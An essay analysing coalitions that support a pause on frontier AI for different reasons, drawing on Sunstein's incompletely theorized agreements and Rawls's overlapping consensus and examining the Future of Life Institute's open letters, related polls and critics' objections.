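# Backing an AI pause for different reasons: the defense from incompletely theorized agreement

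## What it means to agree on a policy but not on the reasons

An AI pause is a temporary or conditional halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. The term also covers a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans across most tasks, until developers meet some condition. People support a pause for largely unrelated reasons. Some think advanced AI could kill everyone. Others worry about jobs, the power of a few companies or what chatbots do to children, and some object on religious grounds. A group whose members back the same policy for different reasons is a mixed-motive coalition. One defense of such coalitions draws on two ideas about people who agree on what to do without agreeing on why. These are the incompletely theorized agreement, from legal theory, and the overlapping consensus, from political philosophy.

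Suppose two people want companies to stop training frontier models. One is a computer scientist who believes that the next few generations of AI may escape human control and wipe out humanity. The other is a translator who has lost half her clients to AI and expects to lose the rest. She finds extinction far-fetched, and he regards unemployment as a problem that governments know how to handle. They would vote for the same bill. They agree that training should stop, but it is much less clear whether they agree on anything else, such as what the halt is for or when it may end.

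### Incompletely theorized agreement

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) asked how courts decide cases when their judges disagree about basic values. He answered that judges look for incompletely theorized agreements, in which they settle on a result and a narrow explanation for it and leave the deeper principle alone. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, Sunstein (1995) described something close to a working procedure, in which judges give no larger explanation than the case needs and move to something more particular when they disagree about an abstraction. To theorize a subject completely, a person would have to accept both a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a concrete conclusion, which Sunstein thought people rarely do on any subject.

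His simplest example is a law protecting endangered species. One person believes that humans have obligations to species, or to nature as such. Another cares about ecological stability. A third wants to keep obscure plants and animals alive because a few of them may yield medicines. All three support the law without having to agree on why. Judges can also support the same outcome for different reasons. Among those who wanted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 US abortion decision that the Supreme Court has since overruled, one might stress respect for precedent, another might stress women's equality or privacy, and a third might doubt that bans on abortion protect many fetuses in practice.

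An agreement can be incomplete at different points, and Sunstein distinguished three kinds accordingly.

People may agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. They may agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. The principle is underspecified, and the people who later specify it are often not the people who agreed to it. Sunstein had in mind the new constitutions of Eastern Europe, and American statutes in which legislators agreed only that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety" and left an agency to decide what that meant.

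People may agree on a mid-level principle but disagree about the theory that justifies it and about how it applies to particular cases. One such principle is that government may not restrict speech unless it can show a clear and present danger. Some supporters defend it on utilitarian grounds, because of its consequences for everyone's welfare, and others on Kantian grounds, because of the respect each person is due. They may also disagree about whether it lets the government stop a particular speech by members of the Ku Klux Klan.

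Finally, people may agree on a particular outcome, and on the low-level rule or standard that accounts for it, without sharing a theory behind either. By an outcome, Sunstein meant a judgment about who wins and who loses a case. Two people can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that it applies to the defendant Jones, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. "Low-level" is a relative term. A justification counts as low-level if nobody presents it as following from a grand theory and it is compatible with at least one such theory, possibly several. Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particular outcomes. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) later used a simpler division between agreements on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech, which help people write constitutions, and agreements on particular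 doctrines and practices, which help them live under one.

Sunstein's fullest illustration is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves. The members ranked them differently, and Sunstein saw a danger that sentences would rise without reason as each commissioner insisted that the crime at hand was worse than those already on the list. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost. But no evidence linked small differences in punishment to differences in crime, and the members were unlikely to agree that deterrence was the whole point of punishment. So the commission gave up on a general theory. It based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences and gave specific, modest reasons wherever it departed from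 them. Stephen Breyer, a commissioner who later joined the Supreme Court, asked why the commission had not rationalized the whole system. "We couldn't," he said, because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. The guidelines were not necessarily good, and Sunstein conceded that the commission may have carried over judgments that rested on ignorance or prejudice.

The computer scientist and the translator could have either of these kinds of agreement, depending on how precise their demand is. If they want a law that forbids training runs above a stated amount of computing power for two years, they agree on a particular outcome, as the supporters of a species law do. If they want training to stop until AI is "safe", they agree on an abstraction, and their position is closer to that of the legislators who wrote "a margin of safety" into a statute. Somebody will later have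 to define "safe". The computer scientist will want proof that humans can control the system, which would do nothing for the translator's income. A coalition can agree to demand a pause while barely specifying its lifting condition, the test that must be met before the pause ends.

Even the precise demand may not fit what Sunstein described, because his judges share a low-level reason as well as a result. The computer scientist and the translator might share one too, such as that companies are releasing these systems faster than anyone can work out the consequences. If they share no such reason, they only happen to demand the same thing, and it is debatable whether his term applies. It might still apply, because he wrote that reasons are "almost always" offered, which allows for exceptions, and the supporters of the species law have no obvious reason in common beyond the wish to protect the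 species.

Sunstein wrote about incompletely theorized agreements chiefly with judges in mind. Judges must decide many cases quickly, in groups, and without having been elected, and most of his arguments for such agreements depend on those facts. He thought the idea also applied to democratic politics, and gave laws on endangered species and on the right to form unions as examples. But he added that in politics no taboo stops people from arguing about first principles, and that large theories drove several of the movements that changed American constitutional law, including the women's movement and the environmental movement. A campaign for a pause is a political movement, so its members have no case to decide by a certain date, and they are free to argue about fundamentals or to leave. Sunstein also noted in a footnote that when people agree for different reasons, each may maneuver to get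 their own rationale written into the result, as can happen in any coalition. He called the resulting bargaining important but did not pursue it.

### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how citizens with incompatible religious, philosophical and moral views could maintain a just and stable society across generations. He thought these differences were permanent in a free society, since only an oppressive state could bring everyone to a single view. He called the broadest of these views comprehensive doctrines, because they cover what is valuable in life and how a person should live as well as how a country should be governed.

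Rawls proposed that people with opposing comprehensive doctrines agree on a political conception of justice. This is a set of moral principles for a society's main political, social and economic institutions and how they fit together, which he called the basic structure. A liberal political conception lists certain basic rights and liberties, gives them priority over other goals, and assures every citizen the means to use them. It draws on ideas already familiar in a democratic culture, such as that citizens are free and equal, and avoids resting on any one religion or philosophy. An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing doctrines all affirm the same political conception, each for their own reasons. Rawls compared the conception's principles to theorems that can be reached from different premises.

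His model case has three parties. A religious believer accepts the basic liberties because her understanding of faith leads to a principle of toleration. A follower of Kant or John Stuart Mill derives them from a general liberal philosophy based on autonomy or individuality. The third party has no such system and simply thinks that these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three accept the liberties as right, not as a concession to keep the peace.

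That last point separates an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that the parties keep only while the balance of power or interest favors it. Rawls compared a modus vivendi to a treaty between two rival states. Each state honors the treaty because breaking it would be against its interests, but would pursue its own goals even to the other's harm if conditions changed. His historical example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither could win, and either side would have abandoned toleration once it became dominant.

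An overlapping consensus should survive the same shift in power. The parties agree on a moral conception and affirm it on moral grounds, so a group that becomes dominant still has its original reason to support the arrangement. For example, a believer whose faith requires toleration has no reason to stop tolerating others when her church gains a majority. Rawls's test of whether a consensus is more than a truce was whether each party would keep supporting it if its own view became dominant.

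A truce can also gain real allegiance over time. Rawls suggested that this happened with toleration, which people first accepted reluctantly as an alternative to endless civil war. Because most people's comprehensive doctrines are loose, people can come to value an arrangement for what it achieves without working out how it fits with their other beliefs. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the doctrine and keep the arrangement. Rawls expected the shift from truce to allegiance to take generations.

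How people arrive at the terms also matters. In *Justice as fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, Rawls (2001) warned against a conception of justice that is "political in the wrong way", meaning one drafted as a workable compromise between existing interests or adjusted to fit whatever doctrines people already hold. He first worked out fair terms for free and equal citizens, and then hoped that people of many persuasions could accept them. Organizers who drew up a demand by asking each faction what it would sign would be doing what he warned against, at least if they claimed to have found a principle of justice.

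Sunstein himself contrasted his idea with Rawls's, also in a footnote. He wrote that both aim at stability and agreement among people with different comprehensive views, but that they are "far from the same". Sunstein was interested in how people who disagree about abstractions can agree on particulars, while Rawls was more interested in the reverse. Sunstein accepted that both happen, but he doubted that actual democracies can count on agreement about abstract principles, because their citizens disagree about justice as much as about the good life, and many distrust abstractions altogether.

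### Where a pause differs

On this contrast, a pause looks closer to Sunstein's idea than to Rawls's, because a pause is one policy and Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a whole society. In the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) held that citizens owe one another reasons that all could reasonably accept on two kinds of fundamental question: constitutional essentials, such as which rights a constitution protects, and matters of basic justice. Ordinary policy can raise such questions, but most of it does not. In the 1987 essay, Rawls gave the use of nuclear weapons as an example of a question that remains disputed even among people who share a conception of justice. He also accepted that, within a just framework, people will often reach a working consensus because their interests happen to converge.

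So a coalition for a pause is not an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense, and by his standards it does not have to be. A defender of the coalition can still ask his question about power. If the translator's side grew strong enough to get whatever it wanted, would it still want a halt to training, or would it settle for a law that protected translators? The answer depends partly on whether she objects on behalf of everyone whose work AI might replace, which is a moral ground, or only to protect her own income.

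The other difference concerns facts. The two people in the example may have the same values, since the computer scientist does not want mass unemployment and the translator does not want to die. They disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do and whether anyone will be able to control it. Rawls thought that agreement on justice was "worthless" without further agreement on how to weigh evidence, so he limited citizens to common sense and the findings of science "when these are not controversial". Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are highly controversial. Supporters of a pause who disagree over them lack a common ground that Rawls thought necessary even among people who already share principles.

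Sunstein was mainly concerned with disagreement about what is right or good, where leaving another person's deepest convictions alone is a form of respect. Some of his examples also involve facts, since the hope of new medicines and the belief that abortion bans do not protect fetuses are both partly predictions. But he thought it appropriate to challenge convictions that rest on demonstrable errors of fact. Forecasts about AI are not demonstrable errors today, but some will become so. If translators' earnings recover over the next five years while AI keeps improving, the translator will have lost her reason for wanting a pause, but the computer scientist will still have his.

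## What pause supporters have agreed on, and why they signed

Since 2023, people who want AI development halted have signed three widely publicized texts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer technology away from large-scale risks, organized all three. Both the demand and the kind of agreement behind it changed from one text to the next.

### The six-month pause letter

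The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 22, 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, had 27,565 signatures by early May. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write safety protocols strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

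The letter gave its reasons as questions: should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of our civilization? A reader could sign because of any one of these concerns. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, staff said they had consulted a few experts while writing it and that the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The staff did not mind that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter, or that some people still thought human-level AI was hype.

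As written, the demand was close to what Sunstein calls agreement on a particular outcome. It had a minimum duration and a reference point, GPT-4, and the institute suggested in the FAQ that a limit on the computation used in a training run could define what counted as more powerful.

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. The study was a course project and was not peer-reviewed. Only about a quarter of the people they contacted chose to reply, so the answers may not be typical of the thousands who signed.

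Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario raised in parts of the letter. Some rejected the request itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the request "was not the right one" and the reasons for it were also wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line".

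They signed anyway, mostly to get somebody's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter made it easier for companies to justify being cautious. The researcher Joe Kwon said he would be happy if it alerted the public to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs, and others talked about misinformation, voice-cloning scams, weapons, badly paid data workers and the power of a few companies.

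Supporters also wanted different things done. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4 and argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity was too high. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinize OpenAI's training data, but he did not want the company to stop what it was doing. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, favored strong regulation of industry but not of research.

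Every signatory who replied to Struckman and Kupiec agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. They shared this reason without all supporting the same measure, which is nearly the reverse of the endangered-species example. Their agreement was closer to the legislators' "margin of safety", except that the letter made a specific demand, which some of them did not want when they signed. A defender of pause coalitions therefore cannot count every signature on the letter as a vote for a pause, since many of these people were endorsing a warning.

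No major AI company paused. Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, some through the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. In a preamble, the institute listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and human extinction, without ranking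 them.

Hardin (2026) quoted some signatories' reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the institute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited the developers' own view that the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, wrote of dignity, justice and "the very foundations of our common humanity". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make a fortune from advertising.

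Some of them also shared a more modest reason. Moore, the actor Stephen Fry and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, all objected to building something humans could not control. Moore, Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that nobody needs superintelligence to get the benefits of AI. An evangelical and an atheist could both hold these views without settling their deeper disagreements, as Sunstein's judges do when they give a narrow explanation for a ruling.

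Gordon-Levitt's reason fits the prohibition less well. Companies can sell advertising and addictive chatbots without building superintelligence, so most of what he complained about could continue. He wrote that such products were what the companies meant when they talked about superintelligence. If he was using the word in that sense, he and Russell signed the same sentence to oppose different things. Signatories also described the demand differently. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same release that experts "want to ban it".

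The statement resembles Sunstein's agreement on a mid-level principle, such as the clear-and-present-danger rule. Its supporters disagree about what justifies the prohibition and would probably disagree about when to lift it. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count toward the consensus, or whether a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote would establish public buy-in. Requiring public buy-in also makes it easier for people with unrelated worries to sign. Even if computer scientists were satisfied that they could control superintelligence, the translator from the earlier example could still withhold her support because superintelligence would end her career.

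According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others soon objected that the statement did not explain how to implement a moratorium, which would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defense of agreeing on a principle first, as constitution-makers often do, but it implies that the signatories had not yet agreed on a policy that anyone could carry out.

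A poll the institute released with the statement offers some evidence about the public's reasons. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The firm also asked whether each of several risks was a good reason not to develop "superhuman" AI. Human extinction and loss of control were each called a good reason by 66%, and the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology by 65%. Mass unemployment appeared only in a separate list about AI as capable as human experts, where 61% called it a good reason.

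The percentages are high enough that many respondents must have accepted several reasons at once. At least 31%, for instance, must have accepted both extinction and concentrated power as good reasons for a pause. So the public may not divide neatly into people who fear extinction and people who fear corporate power. But everyone in the sample, including people who opposed a pause, rated a ready-made list of reasons, and the ratings do not show which reason mattered most to supporters.

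The same poll found disagreement about how long a prohibition should last. Bryson Gillette found that 64% of adults thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or build it only after confirming they could make it safe and controllable. That figure includes the 30% of adults who said never, so nearly half of the people who appear to support a conditional ban would prefer a permanent one.

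### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The third text is longer. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, wrote that the coalition drafted it in several in-person workshops, then ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported that about 90 political, religious and community leaders attended, and that they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen corporate interests dominate other such events. At least 94% of attendees approved each position in the final text.

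The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, groups 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, the concentration of power, human experience (mainly childhood, relationships and mental health), personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Only one principle would prohibit developing superintelligence, and the prohibition could be lifted under the same two conditions as in the 2025 statement. Other principles deal with monopolies, children's emotional attachment to chatbots, data privacy and criminal penalties for executives.

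The endorsers included Steve Bannon, once chief strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, endorsed it too, as did Kim and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA were among the labor groups that signed on.

Their reasons varied at least as much as those of the earlier signatories. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen about the unequal distribution of wealth, the psychological effects of living online and the threat to humanity's existence. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union,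 had a tactical reason as well. Her union could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by itself, but lawmakers would be nervous if it joined forces with religious organizations and some of its political opponents. Tegmark connected superintelligence with ordinary work, saying in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) that it could "by definition" replace every human job.

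Sunstein noted that coalition members may compete over whose rationale goes into a text, but the coalition in New Orleans included many rationales in its text. Evangelicals could point to a principle protecting family and faith communities, unions to one on sharing prosperity, and AI safety researchers to the prohibition on superintelligence. This looks a little like a trade in which each group accepts the other groups' clauses to get its own. The 94% figure is some evidence against that reading, since it suggests that nearly everyone approved of nearly everything, although it was easy to approve a principle that no one was about to enforce.

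Signatories also need not accept any of the principles exactly as written, because they sign under a line stating that they "agree with the spirit of the following principles". The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration. Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the 2023 letter, also endorsed the declaration. Since signatories agree only with the spirit of the principles, his signature does not establish whether he now supports a prohibition on superintelligence.

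Most of the declaration therefore belongs with Sunstein's agreements on abstract principles. Its signatories want companies to share AI's benefits "broadly" and want AI to be free from "perverse" interests, but someone else would have to decide what those words require. A few principles are much closer to particular outcomes, such as denying AI systems legal personhood and requiring labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work.

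The Future of Life Institute and the firm Tavern Research also polled 1,004 likely US voters on the principles. In the institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% agreed with the conditional prohibition on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. Asked to choose between two broad visions, 80% preferred one in which humans stay in charge, society protects children and companies answer for harms, while 10% preferred fast development with few rules. This result is weak evidence of voters' reasons, because those who cared only about children had to choose the same package as those who cared only about human control.

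### From a principle to a policy

Polls from outside the institute also find widespread worry, but less support for a complete halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that view in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he was mainly concerned about people losing their jobs, including himself. The Pew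 Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Fears about control and about work are both common in these polls, but the figures do not link either fear to support for a pause.

Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls on AI policy. In the survey, 82% agreed with the principle that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Offered a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 66% chose the standards and only 21% chose the ban. The ban was stricter than the principle,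 since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, and someone who prefers standards might still accept a ban. Even so, at least close to half of all respondents both agreed with the principle and chose standards over the ban.

The three texts mostly state principles, and some signatories of the one closest to a definite policy did not want that policy. A statute that capped training runs would be an agreement on a particular outcome. Its drafters would have to set a limit on computing power, decide which developers it covered and say when it expired. A court could then rule on whether a company had broken the law. The computer scientist and the translator would both have to accept the same limit, whatever their reasons.

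## Whether agreement without shared premises is legitimate

Suppose the computer scientist and the translator do accept the same limit on computing power. Each might still wonder whether it is right to campaign beside someone whose reasons seem mistaken. A defender of their coalition could argue as follows:

1. People will not soon settle the underlying dispute about what AI will become and which of its harms matter most.
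2. Action is urgent.
3. Each party has a sufficient reason of its own to support the policy.
4. Nobody is deceiving anybody.
5. So the parties may legitimately support the policy together.

The first two steps come from *Bridging the Gap*, by Stix and Maas (2021), who proposed incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy in general but did not propose a pause.

### A proposal for a divided field

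Stix and Maas wrote about two loose camps of researchers, one concerned with present problems such as biased algorithms and the other with much more capable future systems. They thought an incompletely theorized agreement was suitable when a disagreement is intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. A disagreement is intractable, in their sense, if nobody is likely to resolve it soon or if the parties lack the time to reason it through. They applied this to scientific uncertainty as well as to ethics, which matters for a pause because Sunstein wrote mainly about disagreements over values.

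They expected four benefits from cooperation. The public would be less confused. Policymakers would hear integrated proposals from one expert community instead of competing demands from interest groups. The resulting rules would not assume further advances in AI, but would still be relevant if those advances came. And the policies would better suit a technology that raises similar problems in fields as different as health care and the military.

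One of their historical models was the group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. They suggested milder measures for AI, such as norms for publishing research that others could misuse and policies against AI-generated disinformation. A pause would burden its opponents far more than a publication norm would, so its supporters need better reasons.

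Stix and Maas also warned against agreeing on vague principles, such as a call for developers to "ensure responsible AI development". They called this a worst-of-both-worlds outcome because the parties stop debating their differences without gaining a concrete policy. Pause campaigns have a motive to take that risk, since vagueness can broaden their support. In March 2026, about 200 people joined a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race, while earlier US protests about AI safety had drawn closer to 25. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, the organizer, Michaël Trazzi, attracted a larger coalition partly by leaving out the details of how a pause would work.

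Stix and Maas acknowledged that they were assuming both intractability and urgency, and that others might contest either assumption. They also worried that a hasty agreement on one policy could cut off a conversation that would have led everyone to prefer another. For a pause, the assumption of intractability is weaker, because people will find out how capable AI becomes even if they argue forever about what makes a life good. A defender can reply that they may find out too late, and that a pause would give them more time to argue. Urgency is easier to grant, though the computer scientist and the translator would give different reasons for it.

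### Which of Sunstein's reasons apply to campaigners

Sunstein gave seven reasons for judges to favor incompletely theorized agreements. Three of them apply to almost any group that has to act despite deep disagreement. Such agreements let people cooperate when they cannot agree on principles, and they spare people with little time from working out a complete theory. They also let people show respect by leaving one another's deepest convictions alone.

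Two more of Sunstein's reasons apply in part. He thought that a single theory is usually too crude to capture all the values at stake in an area of law. A campaign against AI that considered only extinction, or only jobs, would have the same fault. He also thought that leaving the theory open lets the law change as people learn new facts. That would be an advantage for a pause with a flexible lifting condition, but not for one with a fixed limit and a fixed date.

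The other two reasons depend on what courts do. One is that a judge who rules narrowly leaves the losing side's larger theory intact, so the losers may win the next case. "They lose a decision, but not the world," Sunstein wrote. But a company that has to abandon its next model, or a patient who hopes AI will speed up a cure, would get little comfort from knowing that the reasoning was narrow. The other is that incompletely theorized agreements help courts work with many inconsistent precedents, which campaigners do not have.

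Unlike unelected judges, campaigners are free to argue about first principles, so avoiding such arguments is a tactical choice. It may be considerate, but campaigners cannot defend it as a duty of their office.

### Whether each party has a sufficient reason

Philosophers disagree about whether citizens must share the reasons for a law. Rawls required shared reasons on the most fundamental political questions. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier argued in 2009 for a less demanding standard, convergence justification, under which a law is justified to the public if each person has sufficient reason to accept it, even if those reasons differ. Others only need to see why a person's reason counts as one given that person's own values. An atheist could therefore recognize an evangelical's objection to superintelligence as a genuine reason without sharing the theology.

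This standard only partly helps a mixed-motive coalition. "Each person" includes everyone the law would bind, so it includes AI developers and anyone else who opposes a pause. If some of them have sufficient reason to reject it, the pause fails the test, no matter how diverse its supporters are. Convergence justification can show that supporters do nothing improper by joining for different reasons, but they would need a further argument, perhaps from majority rule or the right to stop people from endangering others, to show that they may impose a pause on everyone else.

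Economists usually assume that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued that unanimity doesn't justify this conclusion when it is spurious, meaning that people agree only because their differences in belief offset their differences in values.

An invented example shows how this could happen with a pause. Group A fears powerful AI but would enjoy the useful tools left over if progress stalled. Group B thinks powerful AI would cure diseases and make everyone richer, but it expects progress to stall, leaving mostly surveillance and spam. Pausing is worth 0 to both groups. The table gives the value each group places on continuing, with a second version of Group B in the last row.

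| Group | If AI becomes powerful | If AI stalls | Probability of powerful AI | Expected value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | +6 | 0.8 | −3.6 |
| B | +8 | −4 | 0.1 | −2.8 |
| B, second version | −2 | −4 | 0.1 | −3.8 |

For Group A, the expected value of continuing is 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 6 = −3.6. For the first version of Group B, it is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.8. Both groups therefore want a pause. But their average belief is a 0.45 chance of powerful AI, and their average payoff is +1 whether AI becomes powerful or stalls. A planner who used these averages would continue, against the wishes of both groups.

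The problem does not depend on averaging the two groups' estimates. Group A wants a pause only if the chance of powerful AI is above one half, and Group B only if it is below one third, so no single estimate gives both groups a reason to pause. If B accepted A's estimate of 0.8, continuing would be worth +5.6 to B, and B would leave the coalition. A would leave if it accepted B's estimate of 0.1, because continuing would then be worth +4.8 to A. If they compromised on 0.45, both would leave.

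Because the groups rely on conflicting estimates, each must think that the other supports the pause by mistake. Supporters of an endangered species law don't have to think this of each other, since a person who cares about ecological stability can also accept that obscure plants may yield medicines. A defender could answer that voters always act on their own estimates, and that no democracy discards votes because the voters would change their minds if they pooled their information. This is a good defense of the groups' right to march together, but it gives less support to the premise that each has a sufficient reason, because at least one group would lose its reason if it learned the correct estimate, whatever that is.

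The second version of Group B avoids this problem because it would also lose from powerful AI, so it prefers a pause whatever the evidence shows. Both groups then support a pause at any probability above one half. A pause is also better on average, since continuing has an average value of −1.25.

Most critics who doubt that AI will become very powerful sound more like the second version. An essay in Scientific American described the real threat of AI as wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination, and dismissed its potential to wipe out humanity as imagined. More capable AI would not obviously reduce any of these harms, and it could make surveillance worse. The journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance technology, and they too would have little reason to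 worry less if it improved. The translator would have even more reason to want a pause if she came to expect powerful AI, because she would lose her remaining clients to it.

The first version of Group B would consist of people who object to AI mainly because they think it doesn't work. Any large coalition probably includes some of them, but AI has improved so quickly that a probability of 0.1 is now hard to defend. Supporters usually explain what they fear, but seldom what would change their minds. A pollster could find out by asking whether they would still want a pause if AI turned out to be far more powerful, or far less, than they expect.

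### The "shared battle" argument

Six days before the pause letter appeared, Gideon Futerman argued in *We are fighting a shared battle* (Deogin, 2023) that the disagreement over how powerful AI will be hardly matters politically. Futerman, who worked on solar geoengineering and posted under the username Deogin, wrote that a few unaccountable companies cause the harm whether AI is a "stochastic parrot", a system that merely strings likely words together, or on the verge of superintelligence. Futerman's remedy in both cases was to slow or stop the companies' research and curb their power.

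Futerman also explained why regulating the use of AI would not be enough. Even if AI is weak, research brings companies money and influence, which make it easier for them to deploy bad systems. If AI is nearly superintelligent, merely building it may be an unacceptable risk.

This is an argument that Group B's +8 in the example is wrong. Powerful AI would be good for Group B only if they shared in the benefits, and Futerman expected the companies to impose their own vision of the future on everyone else. People who accept this argument belong in the second version of Group B, and their agreement with Group A is not spurious.

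David Mathers objected in the comments that harms are much smaller if AI is weak, so the benefits are more likely to outweigh them. He pointed out that wind farms harm wildlife, but that this does not make them bad overall. Futerman replied that even weak AI could cause a catastrophe if a government connected it to nuclear command systems. Mathers thought this danger called for a much more targeted response than a general effort to stop AI companies. Futerman explained that the essay was for people who already believed the risks of the current path were too high, whatever their reasons.

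Mathers was right about nuclear command, because a government can keep AI out of it without stopping anyone from training a model. The final reply is also a large concession, because an argument addressed only to people who already think the risks are too high cannot also show that they have sufficient reason to think so. The argument does give them a reason to work together, provided they want research slowed and would not be satisfied with narrower rules on how companies use AI.

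### Whether anyone is misled

A signature can also mislead by seeming to endorse everything in a letter. The March 2023 letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published nine days after the letter. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and result from what people and corporations do. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed.

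They did agree with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but said these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted a narrative that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

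The best reply is that the four critics were objecting to a theorized text. The letter raised the prospect of nonhuman minds replacing humanity, and signing a petition with only a demand and a modest reason would not have required them to vouch for that. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Gebru later signed a joint statement on AI harms alongside researchers from Google DeepMind, so she was willing to share a text with people from a leading AI company. But the critics wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices, so a shorter letter might have met their complaint about hype without giving them a reason to want a pause.

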